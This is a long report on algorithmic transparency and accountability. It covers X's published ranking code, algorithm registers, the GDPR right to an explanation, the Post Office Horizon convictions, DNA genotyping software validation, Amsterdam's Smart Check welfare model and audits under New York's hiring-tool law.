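Old code could also mislead auditors. X had left parts of the 2023 system in the repository, and they referred to 36 settings that the 2025 version no longer defined. An auditor who didn't check which code was still in use might have reported these settings as secret, or accused X of practices it had abandoned. For example, the explicit boost for paying subscribers no longer operates in the 2025 code.

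The audit covers only what X published and could not confirm which parts run on the live service. It argues that reading the code is still useful alongside tests of the feed itself. A 2024 study with fake accounts found that new users' default feeds leaned to the right. The code can help researchers decide whether to look for the cause in the choice of candidate posts, the weights or paid verification. When the published code can't answer a question, researchers have something specific to request under the EU's Digital Services Act.

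Bekavac and Mayer used AI models to trace references through the code and then checked every claim themselves. The shortage of expert readers that Kemper and Kolkman described is therefore less of an obstacle than it was in 2019. But even expert readers can't examine weights that X has not published.

### The 2026 releases

According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Musk promised on 10 January 2026 to publish within a week all the code that recommends posts and advertisements, and to update it every month. X then released a rewritten system in a new repository.

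Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that X released code for its algorithm but not the model it uses or any information about the training data. X also withheld the ranking weights "for security reasons", although it had published them three years earlier. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher who simulates social networks, said he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed.

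The new design also leaves less to find by reading the code. X (2026) says it has no hand-written rules about which content is relevant, because a model based on Grok learns this from each user's past behaviour. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, researcher Gregor Wiedemann argues that any political bias would now be inside the model, which may have learned that anger keeps people on the platform. This is his expert opinion, and he did not test the model.

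X has since filled some of the gaps. In May it added advertising code and a small trained model, so outsiders can at least run a miniature version of the system. In August it published ranking weights, which had cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). The paper could then test the effect of the change in its own model of how misinformation spreads.

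This is real progress, but X decides what to publish and when. It has not given outsiders a way to confirm that it uses the published weights. A cryptographic commitment and proof could in principle provide one.

### Registers of government algorithms

A government that can't publish its code can at least publish a list of the systems it uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki set up the first city registers in September 2020. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites a count of 69 active registers and similar collections worldwide by 2024. The UK made its transparency standard mandatory for central government departments that year. DWP's record for the advances model, published under that standard, withholds 17 fields.

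Peljto and colleagues assessed two German platforms. MaKI, a self-described transparency register, lists AI systems in public administration. Plattform Lernende Systeme covers 1,305 projects, mainly in research and industry. The researchers turned the requirements of a 2025 proposal for a national register into checklists. Using only what the public could see on each platform, they marked each item as met, partly met, not met or impossible to assess from outside.

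Both platforms did reasonably well at reporting basic facts, such as a system's purpose and the institution responsible for it, but badly at reporting risk. MaKI has fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty, without explanation, for every system the researchers analysed. The other platform published no risk information. Neither let people comment on a particular entry. In May 2026, MaKI listed 115 systems in use, up from 46 at its launch in January 2025, and another 205 that were planned, in development or being retired. Registration is voluntary, and the researchers found no entries from the federal police or the Federal Criminal Police Office, despite credible reports that German police use AI.

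The checklists give a missing logo the same weight as a missing assessment of fundamental rights, so a tally of the results would mean little. It is also unsurprising that a platform for promoting research fails as a public register. The empty fields and missing police systems are stronger evidence because they concern MaKI's stated purpose.

Registers elsewhere are incomplete too. The Netherlands has had a national register since December 2022, but a 2024 study cited by Peljto and colleagues found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Only 5% of entries included an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights. Critics have pointed out that the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers listed mostly uncontroversial systems and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing.

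A public register can also omit systems because of how it defines AI. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act give linear and logistic regression as examples of methods that are not AI. A register that follows these guidelines could leave out a simple scoring formula that decides who gets investigated, even though the public could understand it more easily than most systems that count as AI.

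The Dutch study found that completing an entry made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. This benefit doesn't depend on anyone reading the entry. But watchdogs found the published information of limited use. Registers may therefore improve conduct inside an organisation without doing much to help outsiders hold it to account.

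### Gaming, privacy and trade secrets

One of the three main reasons organisations give for not publishing more is that people will use the information to game the system. Messing noticed that Twitter's code included names such as "HighCryptospamScore", which might help scammers work out what to avoid. The risk is more serious when people can change what the system measures. A spammer can easily reword a message, but a benefit claimant who learns that the model uses age can't change their age. Narayanan adds that platforms can detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it, so he doesn't accept the risk as a general argument against transparency.

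Privacy is a strong reason to withhold records of what individuals have read and liked, and Narayanan thinks it usually prevents platforms from releasing models trained on those records. The weights are a few numbers that the company chose, so privacy doesn't justify withholding them.

Trade secrecy matters most when a government buys software. *Transparency's AI Problem* cites a study of 157 uses of AI by US federal agencies, in which nearly half came from commercial vendors or partnerships with them. The Freedom of Information Act covers only records that an agency controls, and it exempts trade secrets. Some agencies have also promised by contract not to treat a vendor's software as a public record. A person can therefore lose a benefit because of a rule that the government has agreed to keep secret.

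Confidential disclosure to a regulator avoids many of the problems with publishing, because the regulator has no reason to game the system and can protect personal data and trade secrets. Under the Digital Services Act, regulators can already require the largest platforms to explain how their recommender systems work. The Act does not mention source code among the data available to approved researchers, but Bekavac and Mayer find nothing in it that excludes code.

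The public then has to trust the regulator, as with the IMA's finding about DWP's model. A regulator may also lack the staff to examine what it receives. Confidential access therefore suits spam thresholds and personal data, but it is a poor reason to hide a system's existence, purpose or built-in priorities. X's conduct suggests that organisations sometimes overstate the need for secrecy. It published its weights in 2023, withheld them for security reasons in January 2026 and published weights again in August.

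### From code to purposes, tests and impacts

Because code reveals so little about learned models, many reformers now ask organisations to disclose other information, including what a system is for, how they tested it and whom it might harm. A standard developed by a network of European cities covers the source of the training data, any known biases, how staff monitor the system and how people can object to its decisions. Residents can use this information without knowing how to program. But the organisation writes it itself, as free text, and participation is voluntary.

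*Transparency's AI Problem* criticises the broader shift from disclosure to "accountability" and explanation. Its main academic target is the work of Kroll and colleagues, who want organisations to justify a system's features and show that it follows its rules. The essay objects that developers could do this while keeping a great deal secret, and that the public has no part in the process. It makes a similar complaint about a legal right to an explanation, which helps individuals understand decisions about themselves but gives the community no say over whether to use the system. The essay argues that people subject to police facial recognition often want the police to stop using it rather than give a better explanation of a match.

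The essay is right that a proof of compliance comes too late for people who object to the system itself. But publishing source code would not let a community reject a system either, and the criticism is partly unfair to Kroll and colleagues, who do not treat following the rules as all of accountability.

The essay therefore calls for disclosure before governments buy or use such systems, and for contracts that stop vendors from using trade secrecy to withhold information. A 2020 Washington state law requires agencies to write an accountability report, invite public comment and hold at least three community meetings before they acquire facial recognition technology. The essay acknowledges that most people could not use technical disclosures, and relies on journalists and campaign groups to interpret them. It also acknowledges that an impact assessment may be meaningless if the vendor can keep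 the important facts secret.

Even a list of systems can be hard to get. New York City created a task force in 2017 to recommend how the city should use automated decision systems, but would not tell the task force which ones it was using.

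## Can demanding reasons take the place of predicting behaviour?

A list of the city's systems would have helped New York's task force, but it would not have shown why the city used them or whether it should. An overseer can ask the people responsible those questions. In reasoned review, those people must justify the system and its decisions to a reviewer, who tests the justification and can reject it.

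As Kroll argued, an agency can justify its choice of a system without predicting every output. It can also state the facts that justified refusing a particular claim. A reviewer can find either justification inadequate without knowing how the system will treat the next claim.

Most justifications will include test results, so reasoned review still depends partly on prediction. Its main effect is to settle who bears the risk when nobody can predict the software's behaviour well enough. An agency that can't give adequate grounds for trusting its software may not use it, and the people affected don't have to prove that it is faulty.

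### Due process for benefit software

American law gives people two main protections against arbitrary officials. Someone who loses a benefit can demand notice of the reasons and a hearing, and an agency that makes a new rule usually has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automation was undermining both.

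Her main example was Colorado's benefits system. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into its code, which led to hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. One rule stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to state law. The programmers had in effect changed the law without publishing a draft, and probably without realising that they were making policy. Many such systems also kept no record of the rules behind a decision, so a hearing officer couldn't check those rules.

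Citron wanted software to keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. Because people tend to trust computers too readily, hearing officers would have to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's output. Agencies would publish their source code, test it, and avoid automating decisions that call for discretion.

She also argued that courts underestimate the value of expert evidence about software. American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing the person's interest and the risk of error against the cost to the government. Paying an expert $10,000 to examine a program looks absurd if one claimant has lost $500. But if the same fault has cost 2,000 people $500 each, the examination costs $5 per person and could recover a million dollars.

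These remedies work best for software whose rules were written by people. A reviewer in Colorado could compare each coded rule with the statute it was meant to implement. For a learned model, an audit trail can record the claimant's data, the model's version and the score, but the model has no list of rules to compare with the law.

### Reasoned transparency

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr discuss machine-learning models in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019). They call open-ended disclosure of code and records "fishbowl transparency", because it lets the public see what officials are doing. They use "reasoned transparency" to mean that officials explain why they acted as they did.

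American courts can strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency has not reasonably connected the evidence to its choice. Coglianese and Lehr argue that an agency can usually meet this standard by disclosing what it designed a model to achieve, what data it used, and how it checked that the model works, without explaining how the model combines its inputs. They add that courts tend to defer to agencies on technical questions. This deference makes the standard easier to meet, but it may also let a weak justification survive.

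Katherine Strandburg is more cautious in her contribution to *Common Law for the Age of AI* (Chatterjee, Crawford and colleagues, 2019), a law review symposium. She compares designing a decision tool to making a rule, and agrees that explaining the parts of the design that can be explained can serve much of the purpose that giving reasons serves in rulemaking. But when nobody can interpret the model itself, it is harder to judge whether its criteria will suit unusual cases, and harder for subject specialists to work with the data scientists. For example, a caseworker who reads a draft rule may notice that it would penalise people who have just left hospital, but can't notice this in a list of the model's weights.

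Sometimes the agency has no reasons to give because it bought the system. In the same symposium, Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz describe state governments that responded to legal challenges by saying they could not explain their vendors' software. They sum up the usual position as "we cannot be responsible for something we don't understand". They propose that courts treat such vendors as part of the state, so that people can hold them liable for violating constitutional rights. A simpler remedy, which follows from the idea of reasoned review, is to treat an agency's inability to explain the software as a failure to justify the decision.

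### Reasons invented afterwards

The main objection to reasoned transparency is that an organisation can choose a system for one reason, or for none, and give a better one when asked. The same can happen with individual decisions. An employee who suspects that a model flagged a claim may look for grounds to refuse it, and many honest claims contain a small inconsistency that could serve as the reason.

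American courts have a partial answer. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1943, they have generally judged an agency's action only on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. They can also reject a reason they don't believe. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The department said it wanted to help enforce voting rights, but its records showed that the secretary had decided to add the question before seeking a request for it from another department.

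The Court could see this only because it had the records. For software, the equivalent would be dated documents, written before the system goes into use, that set out its purpose, the alternatives and the test results. An agency could publish a cryptographic commitment to them, which would stop it from rewriting them later. It could still give insincere reasons, but it would have to write them before knowing what would go wrong.

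### A ten-euro phone contract

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. An Austrian case shows how little information a company may try to give. A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough.

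Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score indicating very good credit. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. The company provided nothing more, and the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company didn't have to. CK went back to court, where a court-appointed expert thought she should receive the formula, her data, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer.

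In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Even if the procedure is complex, the company must explain which of her data it used and how, in a way she can understand.

According to the judgment, neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right. The right exists so that people can contest a decision, which requires a concise explanation they can understand. If CK had learned that her score was 0.4 times one number minus 1.7 times the logarithm of another, she would still have had to work out which fact had led to the refusal and whether it was worth disputing. The Court suggests that it may be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result.

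This kind of answer suits learned models, because a company can find it by running the model again with different data, even if nobody understands the weights. But the company can choose which reason to give. Suppose a lender refuses a 60-year-old with an income of €1,500 a month. The model would have approved her if her income had been €1,800, or if she had been 50. A letter that mentions only her income is true, but it omits her age, the reason she would be most likely to challenge.

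In CK's case, too, the explanation did not fit the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not rule on whether Dun & Bradstreet had misled her, but said that the company must explain any difference between the score it sent her and the one that led to the refusal. CK had reason to be suspicious because a very good score can't easily explain a refusal. Someone who receives a plausible false explanation has no such clue, so an authority that can inspect the system has to check the explanation.

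The judgment makes such checks easier. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court ruled that a country can't decide the matter in advance.

The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Even if the Court's rulings still bound Britain, the right would be hard to apply to a system like DWP's advances model, because an employee decides whether to refuse the request. Enforcing the right is also slow. More than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the European one, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

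### The Post Office and the presumption

In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove its case, but English law presumes that the computers producing the prosecution's evidence were working properly unless there is evidence that they were not.

A 1984 Act had previously made a computer-produced statement inadmissible unless somebody showed that the machine had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement. The Law Gazette recounts that the Post Office objected to the rule because prosecutions of subpostmasters, who run local branches, might fail for not meeting its "technical requirements". The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and the presumption replaced the rule in 2000.

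The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. When a branch had less than that, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. Bugs could make Horizon report shortfalls that did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015 the courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, about one a week, of theft, fraud and false accounting using evidence from the system. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years.

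A system can work properly nearly all the time and still produce this result. Suppose 12,000 branches complete their accounts every month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one set of accounts in 10,000. That adds up to about 14 false shortfalls a year. Prosecutors look only at branches with shortfalls, so these errors make up a much larger share of the cases they see than of all accounts. Evidence that the system is generally reliable doesn't help a court decide whether a particular shortfall was real.

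In theory, a defendant can rebut the presumption. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if someone shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on the evidence must prove that the software worked. But the organisation that runs the software usually holds the information needed to show a possible malfunction. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, repeatedly asked for Horizon data before her trial in 2010. Fujitsu had just documented a bug that could produce discrepancies in branch accounts, but the Post Office did not disclose it to her, and the court sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

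It is less clear how much the presumption itself is to blame. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it relied on the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. The 1984 rule might not have prevented the convictions. In 1993 the House of Lords held that a store detective who was familiar with the shop's tills could vouch for them, and a Post Office manager could probably have given similar evidence about Horizon.

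### Reform in 2026

An Act of Parliament quashed most of the convictions in May 2024 but left out cases brought by DWP. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, with support from the Post Office, and that its slow reviews were still unfinished.

The presumption has proved harder to remove. In January 2025 the UK government asked for views on changing it. It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It also proposed to exclude breathalyser readings, although a breathalyser calculates its result. Courts deal with very large numbers of driving offences, and the government wanted to keep the system running.

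In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring the 1984 rule. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she proposed a more flexible rule a month later. It would have made computer evidence admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Courts would have been spared from examining every speed camera, while a prosecutor would still have had to justify a disputed system.

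She withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, had the impression that the minister meant to change the rules of criminal procedure instead. He said the minister had also written to him describing stricter requirements in France, Germany and India. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), which mostly took effect in October, deals mainly with other subjects, such as sentencing and support for witnesses.

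A change of procedure would also have to address how people can make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence against them, a question Baroness Kidron raised in remarks recorded by Parallel Parliament. The problem extends beyond Horizon. In March 2026 the first conviction involving Capture, an earlier Post Office program, was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

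*Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, written by academics for the government's consultation, argues that both the 1984 rule and the presumption are out of date. Much of the software in criminal justice now produces probabilities. A court can ask whether Horizon added up a branch's transactions correctly, but software that estimates a probability may run as its makers intended and still mislead a jury.

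### Whose DNA is in the mixture?

Probabilistic genotyping is the main example. A swab from a gun may contain DNA from several people, with some of it degraded or missing. An analyst enters the sample, the suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people contributed. The software calculates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of this DNA evidence if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of this DNA evidence if an unknown person contributed instead

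A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed to the sample as if he did not, which is different from odds of 1,000 to 1 that he contributed. If 10,000 other people were as likely as the suspect to have left the DNA, the odds before the test were 10,000 to 1 against him. A ratio of 1,000 reduces them to 10 to 1 against, or a probability of about 9% that he left it.

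No one can check a likelihood ratio against a known right answer, because different assumptions give different ratios for the same sample. Courts therefore have to judge the reasons for trusting the method. *AI for Judges* (Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt, 2021) describes American judges as gatekeepers who decide whether a jury may hear such evidence. The federal rules require an expert's testimony to come from reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A judge can also exclude evidence that is likely to mislead, which matters because jurors may give a computer's output too much weight. Some states are adding rules specifically for software. Utah, for example, added a rule on machine-generated evidence to its *Rules of Evidence* (Utah Courts, 2026) in March.

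### State v. Pickett

Corey Pickett faced a murder charge in New Jersey after a program called TrueAllele linked him to DNA on a gun and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for the source code to challenge the program's reliability before trial. Cybergenetics, the company that sells TrueAllele, offered to let a reviewer inspect the code, but the reviewer could take only handwritten notes and would risk a million-dollar penalty for a leak. The company said the program had about 170,000 lines, which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour.

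The trial judge refused to order wider access, but an appeal court reversed that decision in February 2021. It held that a court could not decide whether the program correctly implemented the science behind it unless the defence could examine the code and the records of its development and testing. A protective order could keep the company's secrets from its competitors. The judges did not assume that published studies by people with access to TrueAllele were enough, since most of those people had ties to the company or to crime laboratories.

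In an earlier case, in 2016, a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, inspected the code of a DNA program developed by New York City's crime laboratory. He found that in certain cases it discarded some data, which its published description did not mention. The laboratory disputed that this made any real difference, but the defence could now ask why the program discarded the data, and the laboratory had to answer.

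Reading the code leaves much of what determines the likelihood ratio unchecked. A reviewer might confirm that every line matches the specification, but the analyst could have entered the wrong number of contributors, or the sample might be unlike any the laboratory had tested. For those questions, a court relies on validation, the tests a laboratory has to run before using the software in real cases.

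### Validation that meets the standard

The validation standard ASB 018 has applied to probabilistic genotyping since 2020. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines how much compliance with it guarantees, using five validation reports, more than 280 pages in all, from American laboratories that use STRmix, one of the two leading programs. By March 2025, 91 American laboratories were using STRmix, and its makers reported that it had been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

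The researchers listed everything the standard requires and interpreted each requirement as permissively as possible. All five reports could pass under that interpretation. The researchers then compared the reports with what the standard is supposed to achieve.

| What the standard aims for | What the reports contained |
|---|---|
| Tests of the software together with the analyst who uses it | Two laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case has to estimate |
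| Performance criteria chosen in advance | Results described as "expected", with no earlier statement of what was acceptable |
| Enough tests of each kind of sample | One laboratory tested consistency between runs on a single four-person mixture, another on eight mixtures |
| Limits on which samples the laboratory may analyse | None of the reports used the software's failures to set such limits |

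The first gap matters because analysts often get the number of contributors wrong. In one laboratory's tests, they underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software then sometimes failed to identify people who had contributed. The report on these tests claimed that a trained analyst would notice and correct an odd-looking intermediate result, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts do this.

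In tests by Maryland's state police laboratory, the software wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of non-contributors and missed up to 16% of true contributors. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". Those rates may be acceptable for some purposes, but the laboratory had not set a limit beforehand, so no result could have counted as a failure. A 16% miss rate would have failed a limit of 5% but passed a limit of 20%. Judging results without a preset limit is another way to supply reasons after the fact, even if nobody lies.

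Jin and colleagues were looking for the largest gaps the standard permits, so a stricter assessor might have failed some of the reports. Only Maryland's report claimed to comply, and three of the others were older than the standard. The five reports are a small share of the roughly 100 that probably exist. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving such software. But the gaps are in the standard's own wording, which lets a laboratory "address" accuracy or "consider" an error but doesn't specify what the laboratory must do.

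Courts do rely on compliance. In the federal case *United States v. Anderson*, the judge counted it in favour of admitting the evidence. In two others, judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the laboratory's validated range. Those judges could test the prosecution's justification by comparing the samples with limits the laboratories had stated in advance, which a judge cannot do when a report sets no limits.

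### Impact assessments

Courts usually review software after it has contributed to a decision. An organisation completes an impact assessment before using a system, setting out its purpose, likely harms and safeguards. Canada has required one for many automated decisions by federal departments since 2019. A department's answers to a questionnaire place the system at one of four levels, according to how serious and lasting its effects could be. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

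Officials who fill in the questionnaire have to consider matters they might have ignored, and critics can dispute the published answers. But the department answers the questions itself and has a reason to choose answers that put its system at a lower level. Officials assessing a system on paper also have to predict its harm, and reviews are needed because software is hard to predict. A trial on real cases can supply some of the missing evidence, but it helps only if somebody is willing to act on it.

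### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam held such a trial in 2023. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* investigated it two years later with access to the city's documents and data. The city wanted to use a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate more closely. Caseworkers were already making this choice, and the city hoped to find more errors with a model while investigating fewer honest people.

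The city took precautions at every stage. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city chose a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff could see what had raised a score. It tested for bias and consulted outside experts and the Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients and their advocates.

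The first version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than other applicants, even though it never received anyone's nationality. It had learned from past investigations, so it could have reproduced the habits of the caseworkers who carried them out.

The city responded by reweighting the training data, making some past cases count more than others. As a simplified example, suppose caseworkers had marked 60 of 200 Dutch applicants and 90 of 200 others as worth investigating. If each marked case counts as 1.25 for the Dutch applicants and 0.83 for the others, both groups contribute about 75 marked cases. With matching adjustments to the unmarked cases, the model learns from data in which both groups are marked at the same rate. After reweighting, the bias largely disappeared in the city's tests.

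The city then tried Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications over three months. The bias returned, but this time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. A pilot of this size would have wrongly flagged only a few people in each group, so chance may explain part of the reversal. But the earlier test results had not carried over to new applicants. Smart Check also flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

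The second result undermined the city's reason for having the model. If the biased model had found far more errors, the city would have faced a difficult choice, but there was no benefit to weigh against the harm. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for welfare, ended the project in November 2023.

The decision was possible because the city had given a testable reason for using the model, that it would do better than caseworkers, and had measured both. Officials also stopped before the system was in general use, when they had less to lose by admitting failure. The caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although their past choices were a likely source of the original bias.

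The Participation Council opposed using such a model on welfare applicants, however accurate it was, because its members thought it treated applicants as suspects. The city no longer had to answer this more basic objection once Smart Check had failed to meet the goals set for it.

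## What happened when laws began to require audits?

Amsterdam tested whether Smart Check worked and stopped using it when the tests showed that it didn't. Many organisations have less reason to look for faults in software they already use. Lawmakers can force them to look, but must then decide what counts as an audit, who may carry one out and what should happen after a bad result. New York City made these decisions early, in a law on hiring software, and researchers have since studied the law's effects in detail.

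### New York's rule for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use software to help decide whom to hire or promote for jobs in the city. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Enforcement began in July 2023.

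The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), narrows this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a written test 30% each, therefore needs an audit. If it gave all three equal weight, it could use the same software without an audit.

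### Calculating an impact ratio

The audit has to report how often the tool selects people from each group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%. The impact ratio for women is their rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

21% ÷ 30% = 0.70

Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for groups that combine the two, such as Black women. The law does not require them to look at age or disability.

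American regulators generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a low ratio does not prove illegal discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't use the rule and sets no passing score. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of answers to common questions, states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 and keeps using the tool has complied with Local Law 144, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

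In one of the worked examples in the city's rule, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The example includes no suggestion that the employer should do anything about it. An audit may also contain very little data. That ratio comes from just 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median. In another of the rule's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90.

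An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids drawing conclusions from a handful of people, but it also means an audit may never report a ratio for the smallest minorities.

Audits can also miss disparities when a tool scores people instead of selecting them, because the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, whatever score the employer requires. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published audit would show an impact ratio of 1.00, or perfect equality. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

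### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for the documents that the law requires. They checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them and notices to applicants from 13.

An employer with no visible audit may still have complied with the law. It may use no hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't carry enough weight to be covered. It may also have sent notices by email or put the audit on an obscure page. Nobody outside the company can tell these cases apart from a violation, and Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could therefore measure only visible compliance, and could not determine how many employers had broken the law.

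Employers also have a reason not to publish. The penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 might help someone bring one. Some employers avoided the risk by giving up the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly the people who replaced the software chose, and the law does not require anyone to measure that.

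### What the published audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central list, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching employers' and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits by 11 auditors. Some employers had erased earlier results by posting a new audit at the same web address. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

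In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, because a full audit can contain more than 20 ratios. If each of 20 ratios had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some of the low ratios probably reflect real disadvantage, and others probably reflect chance, particularly in small groups.

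The data behind the ratios was often poor. Auditors are supposed to use records of how the tool treated real applicants, but may use "test data" if there are too few records. The city set no requirements for test data. About 16% of the reports relied on it, and in one case the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores favour no group, so nobody can learn anything about the tool from such an audit.

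Auditors also disagreed about how to do the calculation. The city's definition compares each group with the most selected group, so no ratio can be above 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had left out some groups when choosing the comparison group.

A more common problem was that many applicants didn't state their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors to infer it. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than had provided it. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.90, and also assesses 50 people whose sex is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.60.

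Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that reported how many people were missing. In the worst case for each group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the worst case is unlikely. If the missing applicants were instead distributed among the groups like the known ones, 28% could have been below 0.8. The published ratios are therefore much less certain than their two decimal places suggest.

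### One average for many jobs

An employer can rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, as long as that employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for another. For each job, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.60. In the pooled data, the tool advances 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1.00.

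Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found a similar effect in real data. They studied about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics, a hiring-software company, screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position recommended some of the applicants. Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. No racial group had a ratio below 0.8.

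The researchers then examined each position separately, counting it only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% met both conditions. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The researchers knew the race of only about 40% of applicants, so the true figures could differ. The data also comes from many countries and from before the New York law took effect. But this is the calculation the law requires, and pooling the positions hid disparities that would have been visible if each job were examined separately.

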